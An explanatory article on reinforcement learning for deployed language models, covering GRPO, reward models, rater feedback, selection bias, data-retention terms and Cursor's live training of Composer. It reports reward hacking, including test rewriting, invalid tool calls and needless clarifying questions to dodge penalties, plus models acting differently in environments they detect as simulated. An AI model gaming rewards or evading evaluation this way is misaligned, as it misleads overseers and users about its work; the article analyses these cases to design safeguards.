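# Safeguards in production reinforcement learning for language models: feedback, reward checks, constraints, rollout diversity and monitoring

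## How reinforcement learning continues after a model is released

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it act, scoring each act, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring acts become more likely. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, then learns from written examples how to answer requests. Developers then use RL to make the model more likely to give answers that people prefer or that pass some test.

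For a while, reinforcement learning (RL) was the last step before a model's release. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarizes the recipe of the early ChatGPT period as about 10,000 example answers, a model of human preferences built from comparisons on about 100,000 prompts, and one RL run on about 100,000 more prompts. By 2026, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude involve many rounds of training. A company can also continue training after a release, partly on signals from users of the released version.

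Each further round of training can improve the model, but it can also make it worse, sometimes in ways its scores don't show, so developers add checks to the process. Following one round from beginning to end shows where those checks can go.

### One round of the loop

The round begins with prompts, the requests or tasks the model will attempt. A developer may write them, generate them with another model, or take them from real use.

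The model then answers. In RL, the model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Software draws answers at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. One complete attempt is a *rollout*. A rollout may be a single reply from a chatbot, but it can be very long for an agent, a model that works with tools. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the makers of the Cursor code editor, treats the whole series of actions leading to the final state of the code as one rollout, including each action's tool calls and their results.

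Each rollout receives a single number called the *reward*. The *grader* that assigns it can be a program that runs tests on code, a fixed rule such as a penalty for length, or a *reward model*, which has learned from human judgements to predict how good a response is. Lambert notes that older RL research treats the reward as a part of the environment that the designer can't change. In language-model training, the designer builds the reward, which gives flexibility but also means that the reward is only an estimate of what the designer wants. The estimate is also coarse, because one number normally covers the whole response.

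Next comes the weight update. The weights are the numbers inside the model that fix its probabilities, billions of them in a large model, and the update shifts them so that average reward rises. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives the standard formula for the direction of the shift:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\cdot R(s,a)\right]$$

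Here θ stands for the weights, J for the average reward, s for the prompt and its context, a for the answer that the policy π gave, and R for the reward. For each sampled answer, the formula takes the change in the weights that would make that answer more probable and multiplies it by the answer's reward, then averages the results. A negative reward reverses the change, which makes the answer less probable.

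The formula holds only for *on-policy data*, which are rollouts sampled from the policy that is about to be updated. After one update, the stored rollouts come from a slightly older policy, so strictly the developer has to sample again. In practice, large training runs use some slightly outdated rollouts. For Composer 2, separate machines generate rollouts and compute updates at the same time. Cursor sends new weights to the generating machines, even halfway through a rollout, to keep the gap between the old and new policies small. Many developers also keep the policy close to a reference model by penalizing KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

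The developer periodically saves the model's weights as a *checkpoint*, which engineers can test, serve to users or restore later. Good tests use tasks the model wasn't trained on, under realistic conditions. Cursor, for instance, runs each evaluation against a frozen copy of its production software, so that the checkpoint has the same tools as it would in a customer's editor. If the developer is satisfied with the results, it releases the checkpoint. Users then rate the model, correct its work, complain or stop using it. For the next round of training, the developer can turn those reactions into new prompts or training data for the reward model, or use them directly as rewards.

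### How a reward becomes an update

Full marks carry much more information on a prompt that the policy nearly always fails than on one it nearly always gets right. Many RL methods therefore replace the raw reward in the formula with an *advantage*, which measures how much better the rollout scored than some baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes the baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt, while some other methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate it. RLinf's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, part of the manual for an RL software library, gives saving computing power as the reason to drop the critic.

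For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, rollout i has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one of four rollouts for a programming task passes the tests, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The pass is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. The squares of these distances add up to 0.75. Dividing by three, one less than the group size, as is usual for a sample, gives 0.25, whose square root is the standard deviation, 0.5. Dividing each distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +1.5 for the pass and −0.5 for each failure. Hugging Face uses the same convention in its online course on the method, with a group of eight. Code that divides by four instead of three gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

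The advantage applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its rollout, so an unnecessary step in the passing attempt gets the same +1.5 as the line that fixed the bug. If all four rollouts pass or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal.

Dividing by the standard deviation greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour among rollouts that are all equally correct. Suppose all four rollouts solve the task, but a minor style rule lowers one rollout's reward by 0.01. The rewards are then 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, and the advantages are +0.5 for the first three and −1.5 for the last, the same as if it had failed the task. Cursor leaves the division out of Composer 2's training for this reason.

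These formulas don't depend on how a rollout earned its reward. Suppose the single pass in the first group came from an attempt that rewrote the tests, while the other three tried honestly and failed. The attempt that cheated still gets an advantage of +1.5. *Reward hacking* is gaining high reward by a route the designers did not intend. The model doesn't have to plan it, because random sampling occasionally produces an unusual attempt, and the update makes attempts that earn high reward more common. GRPO also gives a success a larger advantage when it is rarer. The advantage of a single pass in a group of G is (G − 1)/√G, which is 1.5 for four rollouts, about 2.5 for eight and 3.75 for sixteen. This helps when the rare success is a real discovery, but it spreads a trick just as fast.

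Models can exploit gaps in a grader in mundane ways. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, mention splitting code into artificially small functions to satisfy a complexity metric. A gap like this does more damage than random grading errors, because random errors partly cancel, while a consistent gap pushes the model in the same direction every time.

### Training between releases, and training on live use

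Companies continue reinforcement learning after a release in two ways. Usually, users work with a fixed version while the company trains its successor on simulated tasks and stored feedback, then releases it some months later. A simulated task might be a copy of a software project with a feature missing, plus tests that check whether the model has added it. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) describes imitation banking sites for models that will act on the web. Stored feedback includes ratings from paid workers and records of what earlier users did. In the second, rare approach, the company serves a checkpoint, converts users' reactions into reward within hours, updates the same model and serves the result. Cursor does this with its code-completion and programming models.

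AI Engineer (2026), in notes on a conference talk, describes a range of approaches, from training once on a batch of old records, to collecting data and retraining daily, to updating the model after each request. According to the notes, many enterprises are still at the one-time batch. A research prototype from Princeton, described in The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, is an example of the last approach: the model answers one request while an evaluation model scores the previous answer and a third component updates the weights. Models can also learn from users without RL. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collects the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud ended up with after a suggestion and trains the model to imitate it, with no reward involved.

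Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how rare live training is. Jain called Cursor's practice unusual in September 2025, and wrote that most other providers used static datasets or paid labelers and released a new model every few months, but this is one company's account of its competitors. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reach the same judgement about deployed RL in general, which they call "train-then-fix". For language models, however, they rely on Cursor's own post, so their paper adds little independent evidence.

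Other sources also suggest that language models generally do not learn from use after release. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) starts from the premise that models are released in a fixed form and do not improve through use, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) from the premise that effective methods for learning directly from user conversations are still missing. Each paper then proposes a method to fill the gap, which is some incentive to exaggerate it. The commentary *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* says the large laboratories are betting on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated environments and discarding deployment data. None of these sources surveys industry practice. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so a company could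 be training a released model on live use without outsiders knowing.

Even Cursor relies on simulated environments, which Jackson and colleagues call the primary way of training coding models like theirs. Cursor also lists more complex RL environments among the improvements behind its later Composer 2.5. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) credits Cursor with the first success of online RL in a production service. This overlooks the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose self-updating system for matching drivers with riders dates to 2021, according to Behdin and colleagues. Cursor may well have been first for language models.

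Most of the obstacles to training on live use are practical. GRPO trains on groups of attempts at the same prompt. A simulated task can supply these by running a thousand identical copies in parallel, but a live user usually asks once and sees one answer. Live use also seldom produces a numerical score. As *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* explains, it returns text, such as an error message or a description of what happened. Training servers typically cannot access the user's environment, and building a reward for every new setting is impractical. Each update also makes earlier rollouts stale, so a live loop needs a release process that takes only hours.

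The advantage of live training is that it involves real users, whom Jackson and colleagues find much harder to simulate than a computer. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, adds that a model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake, and then behaves differently than in production, trying tricks to get a better reward. Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed system with a usable reward signal should never stop learning, because conditions change after release. The model's own output alters what users do, software and habits change, the company's goals shift, and users make requests that no training set contained. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the opposing view that a model with a long enough context window (the amount of text it can take into account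 at once) could learn a job within a session, with no change to its weights.

### Where a safeguard can attach

A safeguard can act at seven places in the loop.

| Place | What a check there can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback data | Careless or coordinated ratings, duplicates, records that should never enter training | Flattery and plausible errors that honest raters like; faults that users never notice |
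| Grader | Broken tests, known tricks, scores that disagree with a trusted second check | Tricks that nobody has seen yet; anything the grader does not read |
| Update rule | Sudden large changes in the policy; one freak reward that dominates a batch | Harmful changes that need only a small movement. The rule has no view of content, and slows good learning along with bad |
| Sampling | Rollouts that have shrunk to near-copies; groups whose rewards are all equal | Bad answers that happen to be varied |
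| Training monitor | A jump in reward, a collapse in some behaviour, reasoning that describes a trick | Misbehaviour that looks normal in whatever the monitor reads; faults that appear only in real use |
| Release decision | Losses of quality or safety on anything the tests measure, before users meet them | Faults outside the tests; effects that build up over weeks of use |
| Live traffic | Real failures and misuse on real requests, in time to block some of them or restore an older checkpoint | Harm that precedes the alarm; consequences outside the product, such as code that breaks a month later |

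Several of these checks can fail together. If the release tests score answers with the same reward model used in training, a policy that has learned to exploit that reward model will pass them. In training between releases, the grader, the training monitor and many of the release tests are all applied to the model's behaviour on simulated tasks, so the change of behaviour Cassano describes can make all their results misleading.

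Checks on live traffic avoid that problem, but in near-continuous training the live traffic is also the training data. A fault reaches users first, and if they react well to it, the next update makes it more common. Developers also have little time to stop it. A company that trains between releases can spend weeks testing a checkpoint, but one that replaces its model several times a day has to rely mostly on automatic tests to decide whether to release each version.

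## Collecting human feedback from raters and users

Human feedback for training comes from raters, whom a company pays to assess answers, and from people who use the product. Raters give considered judgements, in whatever quantity the company can afford. Users produce far more data at almost no cost, but they decide when to give it, and they never intended much of it as a judgement of the model.

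### What paid raters do

In a paired comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Many developers also ask how strong the preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, participants rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

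A comparison measures only relative preference, so a rater may prefer one answer while thinking both are bad. The company gets comparisons as fast as it buys them, but they are expensive. Lambert writes that open research groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. Comparisons also mislead when raters judge only what they can see in a few minutes. Raters who don't check the facts can prefer a long, confident answer to a short, correct one, and Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of training on human feedback.

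Experts grade answers against written criteria, often called a rubric, instead of giving an overall impression. A doctor grading a medical answer might give five points for naming the warning sign that needs an ambulance, three for the right dose and two for plain language. An answer that gets only the dose wrong scores seven out of ten. The score measures only whether the answer meets the written criteria, so it misses any requirement left out of them. Experts are scarcer than ordinary raters, so they provide fewer grades. They may also want different things from an answer than users do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, give this possible difference as their reason for training on users' reactions.

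Some companies also pay raters to explain their choice in writing, because it is easy to pick the better of two answers for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The human rater preferred answer A because answer B contained historical errors. A model acting as judge also preferred A, but it declared both answers factually correct and praised A's structure. Wang and colleagues compared the written reasons of several such models with those of human raters. When they picked the right answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique 26% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34%. A second model made the comparisons, so these rates also contain some error. Written critiques are costly, and most existing datasets contain only the choices.

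### What users leave behind

A thumbs up, thumbs down or heart takes one click and measures how the user felt at that moment, but few users give one. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart. Their training set of a million examples included 100,000 messages with hearts. At that rate, collecting them would take about 100 million messages.

Those hearts came disproportionately from conversations involving emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations or personal writing, and people often used them to say a warm goodbye. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, though, and a person who already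 likes the product is more likely to both click hearts and come back.

The main problem with such clicks is that their absence is hard to interpret. Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as a negative example, so a correct answer to a tax question that received no heart counted the same as a useless one. Their reward model also gave lower scores to some valid refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so they kept the data and used a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

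Written complaints are more informative, and most are ordinary messages in the conversation, such as "Could you label the y-axis?", rather than formal reports. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sorted these messages into praise and four types of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error with a correction, and asking for clarification. They read 109 conversations from two public collections and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. In WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback. The WildChat sample is small, and most of the other conversations came from an earlier project that had picked them for their feedback, so the true rate is probably lower.

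Feedback in users' messages can mislead because software has trouble finding it and because users sometimes reward the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to search for feedback. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were correct. Praise was a worse guide to quality than complaints. In the other collection, gathered from a site where people compare chatbots, many of the praised exchanges were ones in which users tried to talk the model out of its safety rules and used compliments to encourage it.

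Even a genuine complaint does not always make good training data. Liu and colleagues showed a stronger model the complaints, had it rewrite the criticized answers, and then trained on the rewrites. Using the content of the complaints helped on short questions written for a benchmark, but not on longer, more complex ones.

Users produce implicit signals in almost every session just by working. A programmer who keeps the model's edit found it good enough at the time, but may have missed a bug. Deleted code may have been fine until the plan changed. Someone who presses "retry" may dislike the answer or may want a second version of a poem. Abandonment is the hardest signal to interpret, since a user who leaves after one answer has either got what they came for or given up. Developers can narrow this down by combining signals. A user who leaves just after copying the answer probably got what they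 needed, while one who leaves after asking the same question three times probably gave up. Cursor's live training relies on signals like these.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Comparisons produce winners, but training needs a number for each answer. The Bradley-Terry model converts one into the other. It gives each answer i a score sᵢ, and assumes that the probability of i beating j depends only on the gap between their scores:

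$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

The gap is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. Suppose 75 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is ln 3, or 1.10, above B's. If 60 of 100 raters prefer B to C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and B's score is 0.41 above C's. Only the gaps matter, so we can set C's score to 0, which puts B at 0.41 and A at 1.50. Although nobody has compared A with C, the model predicts that A would win with odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time.

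A reward model extends this to answers that no rater has seen. It reads a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score r(x, y). For each comparison in the training data, with winner y_w and loser y_l, training tries to reduce the loss

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores two answers at 1.2 and 0.4, which predicts a 69% chance that raters prefer the first. If they do, the loss is 0.37. If they prefer the second, the loss is 1.17, and the update pushes the two scores towards each other harder than it would have pushed them apart. Han and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry loss for the reward model that judges helpfulness. Because a heart applies to a single message rather than a pair, they trained a classifier to predict the probability that a message receives one.

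The model assumes that a single scale can describe everyone's preferences. If raters prefer A to B for its tone, B to C for its detail and C to A for its accuracy, no set of scores fits. A 75% win rate for A could mean that everybody leaned slightly towards it, or that three quarters of raters loved it and a quarter found it offensive. Both cases produce the same scores and therefore the same training.

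Careless ratings do less damage than a bias that many raters share. If a fifth of the raters click at random, A's share against B falls from 75% to 70% and the gap between their scores shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85, but A still comes out ahead. A shared bias is like a consistent flaw in a grader, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove it.

### How often raters agree

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes one of the larger recent measurements of agreement between raters. Three experts from a pool of sixteen judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports that AI had written in response to Chinese and English queries. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

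People tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers usually report kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. With p_o = 0.714 and p_e = 0.5, kappa is 0.428, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and lowest for the arts (0.348).

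The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels, and its own model reached 65.7%. The limit is probably higher. With these labels, a model that always picked the report most experts prefer would match a single new expert 71% of the time if every pair were either obvious or a pure toss-up, but about 83% of the time if all pairs were equally difficult. So some of the gap that the paper attributes to ambiguous cases may be the model's own error.

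Other studies give different figures, partly because they offer raters different choices. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39% of items, two agreed on 53%, and all three chose different labels on the remaining 8%. The paper calls this a high level of consistency, since random guessing would produce full agreement on only 6% of items. On average, though, two annotators agreed on only about 57% of items.

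*TaP* (2025) describes a method for generating preference data automatically. Human raters in the study compared pairs of answers to 300 prompts, with ties allowed, and agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. Language models doing the same task agreed with each other over 90% of the time. Agreement among models is a weak reason to replace people with them, because models that learned from similar data can share the same mistakes.

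People are also inconsistent in their own preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. When their original preference had been slight, they chose the same side in 17 of 29 cases (59%). The sample was small, but because of these results the researchers tested models only on comparisons where someone had found one answer much better. This gives cleaner results but leaves out the close calls.

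Very high agreement can be uninformative too. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a model should use a person's stored preferences, one annotator approved all 200 items and the other approved 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, yet kappa was 0. Annotators could produce these figures by approving items without reading them, so the figures are no evidence that either annotator could spot a bad item.

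### When only some users click

Paid raters answer every question they are given, but users choose whether to rate, which can introduce selection bias. If satisfied users are more or less likely to rate than dissatisfied ones, the average rating will be wrong no matter how many ratings come in.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 8,000 of which satisfy the user. Satisfied users click thumbs up 1% of the time, while dissatisfied users are annoyed enough to click thumbs down 6% of the time. The company receives 80 thumbs up and 120 thumbs down, which is a 40% approval rate, even though 80% of the answers satisfied the user.

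Weighting corrects this by counting each click in inverse proportion to the probability of receiving it:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{\sum_i y_i/p_i}{\sum_i 1/p_i}$$

Here yᵢ is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, and pᵢ is the chance that a user who felt that way would click. Each thumbs up stands for 1/0.01 = 100 answers, and each thumbs down for 1/0.06 ≈ 17. The 80 thumbs up then represent 8,000 answers and the 120 thumbs down represent 2,000, which brings approval back to 80%.

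The company has to estimate the click rates from other data. It could show a one-question survey to a random sample of users, get an answer from nearly all of them, and compare the answers with the clicks. The survey alone would give the overall approval rate, but the weights are still useful because the company can apply them to the clicks, which are numerous enough to train on. In this example, each thumbs up would count six times as much as a thumbs down in the reward model's loss.

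Weighting by characteristics the company knows, such as country or subscription, would not have helped. Those weights correct for one country clicking more than another. Here, whether users click depends on how satisfied they are, and the company can't observe the satisfaction of users who don't click.

The correction also fails if click rates change and the company keeps using the old ones. Suppose the next version of the chatbot satisfies only 7,000 of 10,000 users, and most of the dissatisfied ones now leave without rating it, so only 2% of them click. The company receives 70 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down. Raw approval rises from 40% to 54%, and the estimate using the old weights rises from 80% to 87.5%, although true approval has fallen to 70%. A company that releases new versions often would need to repeat its survey for each one.

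Weighting cannot recover the opinions of groups that never click, because they leave no data. Groups that rarely click are nearly as difficult. At a click rate of 0.1%, one person's rating stands for a thousand answers, so a few odd clicks can skew the result. The survey can also have selection bias if busy or angry people dismiss it. Even a perfect correction only recovers how satisfied users were, and users can be satisfied with a wrong answer. OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it flattered users is a well-known example of this gap between approval and quality.

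### Checking the feedback

Developers can test paid raters by showing them the same comparison twice, some days apart, with the answers swapped. A rater who picks the left-hand answer both times is probably not reading. Some disagreement is normal, as the repeat test above showed, so it makes more sense to compare a rater with colleagues on the same items than to demand perfect consistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also used attention checks. These checks, together with rules against incomplete pairs and abnormal behaviour, removed 151 of 972 judgements (about 16%).

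Calibration corrects for careful raters who use different standards. On a grading scale, one expert may average 3.1 and another 4.2 over the same answers. The developer can subtract the difference or have them discuss cases until their standards converge. Developers can also mix in items with a known correct answer and give more weight to raters who do well on them. If raters err independently and both answers start out equally likely to be right, the right weight for each vote is ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is the rater's accuracy. A rater with 90% accuracy gets 2.20 and a rater with 60% accuracy gets 0.41, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters. The formula gives the weaker raters too much combined weight when they all make the same error, because their votes are then closer to one vote than to five.

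Ratings are expensive, so it helps to collect them where the reward model is unsure. A developer can send raters the pairs for which the model gives each response close to a 50% chance of being preferred, or on which several reward models disagree. Rating a pair that the model already predicts at 95% usually improves the model little. The uncertain pairs are often also those on which people contradict themselves, so each one may need several raters before it has a reliable label. Developers still need a random sample as well, partly to catch cases where the model is confident and wrong, and partly because average scores on hard cases are a poor guide to ordinary use.

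Companies also need to protect user feedback against spam. They can limit how much one account contributes, discount new accounts, remove near-identical comments and look for bursts of ratings from accounts with similar histories. People can also poison feedback by submitting ratings meant to teach the model behaviour that its developer doesn't want. Coordinated ratings are hard to tell from sincere ones, because a real fault in a new version also produces a sudden wave of similar complaints. Unreliable paid raters are hard to identify too, because a rater who keeps disagreeing with the majority may be careless or may be the only one who knows the subject. Removing everyone who disagrees will raise the agreement figures even if the labels don't improve.

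### Consent, retention and redaction

The companies' terms also affect what feedback is used in training. This table gives the main terms for personal accounts at three laboratories in the second half of 2026. The terms come from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and *How long do you store my data?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its accompanying privacy answers.

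| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary chats | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro; users can turn it off | If the user allows it | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| What goes with a rating | The entire conversation, even after an opt-out | The entire conversation | Context that includes the last 24 hours of chats, even with "Keep Activity" off |
| Storage of ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | 18 months by default; up to 3 years after human review |
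| Private mode | Temporary chats: no training, storage for up to 30 days | Incognito chats: no training | Temporary chats: no training, storage for 72 hours |

A company can therefore collect much more than the rating itself. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that when a user rates a response, the whole conversation may be used for training, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic keeps rated conversations for 5 years, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to 3 years. The 24 hours of context that Google collects can include uploaded files and material from connected apps.

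Anthropic's current terms date from 2025. According to Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Anthropic previously trained only on chats from users who had turned the setting on, and now trains on users' chats unless they turn it off. Anthropic describes this as a choice, and it did require existing users to make a selection before they could continue. How free that choice was depends a lot on how the screen presented it.

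Opting out of training doesn't stop every use of a person's chats. Anthropic may still train its safety systems on conversations that those systems flag, and keeps such conversations for up to 2 years. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, its programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, whatever the user's setting. Google still uses chats to protect its services, with help from human reviewers. If a person opts out later, Anthropic stops using their chats for future training, but doesn't remove them from training runs already under way or models already trained. OpenAI and Anthropic remove deleted chats from their systems within 30 days, with exceptions such as legal obligations.

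OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic again makes an exception when someone uses the rating button. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that an organization's owner can switch the button off for all members. OpenAI's API customers can choose to share data.

The companies give little detail about redaction. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes removing the link to the user's ID and using automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them. Removing a name or an email address doesn't make a conversation anonymous, since people also describe their jobs, illnesses and families. Neither OpenAI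 nor Anthropic gives a figure for how much of this information its tools miss.

These protections make the quality checks harder. A company needs account identities to notice that 500 ratings came from ten people, so it has to check for this before removing the identities. Anthropic also doesn't combine a rating with the same user's other conversations, so it can't compare a complaint with that person's other requests. Opt-outs add a selection bias. When OpenAI users opt out, their conversations are mostly excluded from the training data, but the ones they rate can still be included. The company may therefore learn about these users mainly from conversations that pleased or annoyed them enough to leave a rating.

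## Training on the behaviour of live users

Cursor calls the live training of its programming agent, Composer, "real-time RL". The company first used the method for Tab, its code-completion model. Jackson and colleagues described the Composer version in March 2026.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

The cycle begins with instrumentation, code inside the editor that records what a user does after Composer acts. Data pipelines collect these records, and Cursor converts them into rewards. One cycle uses billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint.

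Cursor keeps most of the reward function secret. Part of it depends on the edits Composer makes, and Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular output. Jain was more open about Tab and gave a simplified version of its reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

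$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Tab therefore earns the most reward on average by showing nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. After training with a more complicated reward of this kind, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

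Once Composer's rewards are ready, Cursor computes the weight update and runs regression tests to check whether the new checkpoint has become worse at anything. These include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. According to Cursor's report on Composer 2, the median task requires changes to 181 lines of code and has a description of only 390 characters. Cursor has also built tests of ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions that the agent should answer without touching the code. If the checkpoint shows no significant regressions, Cursor deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

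Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency (the time users wait) fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes, margins of error or starting levels. If 80% of edits had stayed in the code before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring the share to 81.8%. That would be a useful gain for a product with heavy traffic, but few users would notice it.

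Live training requires a model that already works well. Cassano explained that people won't use a bad model, so it would never get the feedback it needs to improve. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides computing infrastructure for Composer, also pointed out in the same interview that a failed attempt in simulation only wastes some computing time, while a failed live attempt gives a user a bad experience.

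### Why Cursor keeps the data fresh

The five-hour cycle lets Cursor train each checkpoint on data that the same checkpoint or a nearly identical one produced. The policy-gradient formula requires such on-policy data.

Suppose Composer asks a clarifying question on 5% of requests, and those sessions earn above-average rewards. An update raises the rate to 12%, which is about right. If Cursor then trained again on the old sessions, questions would still earn high rewards, because Composer was asking only about the most confusing requests when those sessions were recorded. The second update might raise the rate to 20%, where the extra questions annoy people, but only new sessions would reflect that annoyance. One reason Jackson and colleagues give for avoiding old data is that it makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

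Even fresh data is noisy because there is no group of attempts at the same request to compare. A low reward may mean that Composer did badly or that the task was hard, so Cursor needs large batches to average out the noise. Cassano called the process "pretty inefficient", partly because the training hardware sits idle for long periods while Cursor collects data from the new checkpoint.

He expects the cycle to lengthen again as agents take on longer tasks. Composer now gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If it works alone for several hours, users will respond less often, but each response should be more informative because they will be judging finished work.

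### Two ways Composer avoided a bad reward

Composer opens files and runs commands through tool calls, which fail if their format is wrong. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained invalid calls. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the attraction. Suppose a successful attempt earns +1 and a failed attempt earns −1. With a probability of success p, an honest attempt has an expected reward of

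$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

On a hard task with a 20% chance of success, the expected reward for trying is −0.6. A broken call removes the example from training, which has the same effect on the update as a reward of 0. Breaking the call is therefore better than trying whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

Training can encourage an action that never appears in the training data. Suppose Composer makes an honest attempt at the hard task 98% of the time and a broken call 2% of the time. The honest attempts receive an average reward of −0.6, so the update makes them less likely. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, broken calls become more likely, although nothing has rewarded them directly, and the next update increases their probability again.

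Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. The size of the penalty matters, but Cursor hasn't published it. With a penalty of −0.3, a broken call would still score higher than a real attempt on any task with less than a 35% chance of success, where 2p − 1 is below −0.3. A penalty of −1, the same as for an ordinary failure, would make a real attempt the better choice on every task that Composer has any chance of completing.

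Penalizing bad calls through the final reward works less well in long sessions, where one mistake among hundreds of calls hardly changes the total. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise method for its simulated training. When the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. For that turn only, it then trains the model so that its probabilities without the hint move towards those with the hint.

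In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from its edits, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. As with the broken calls, Composer could avoid an expected loss by choosing an action that counted as zero.

A good programmer asks questions when a request is ambiguous, so Cursor couldn't simply penalize asking. The reward needs a point at which asking stops being worthwhile. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.4 for each question would make Composer ask only when its chance of success was below 30%. Cursor's actual reward had no such point, and Jackson and colleagues write that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. The company noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, but it hasn't explained how.

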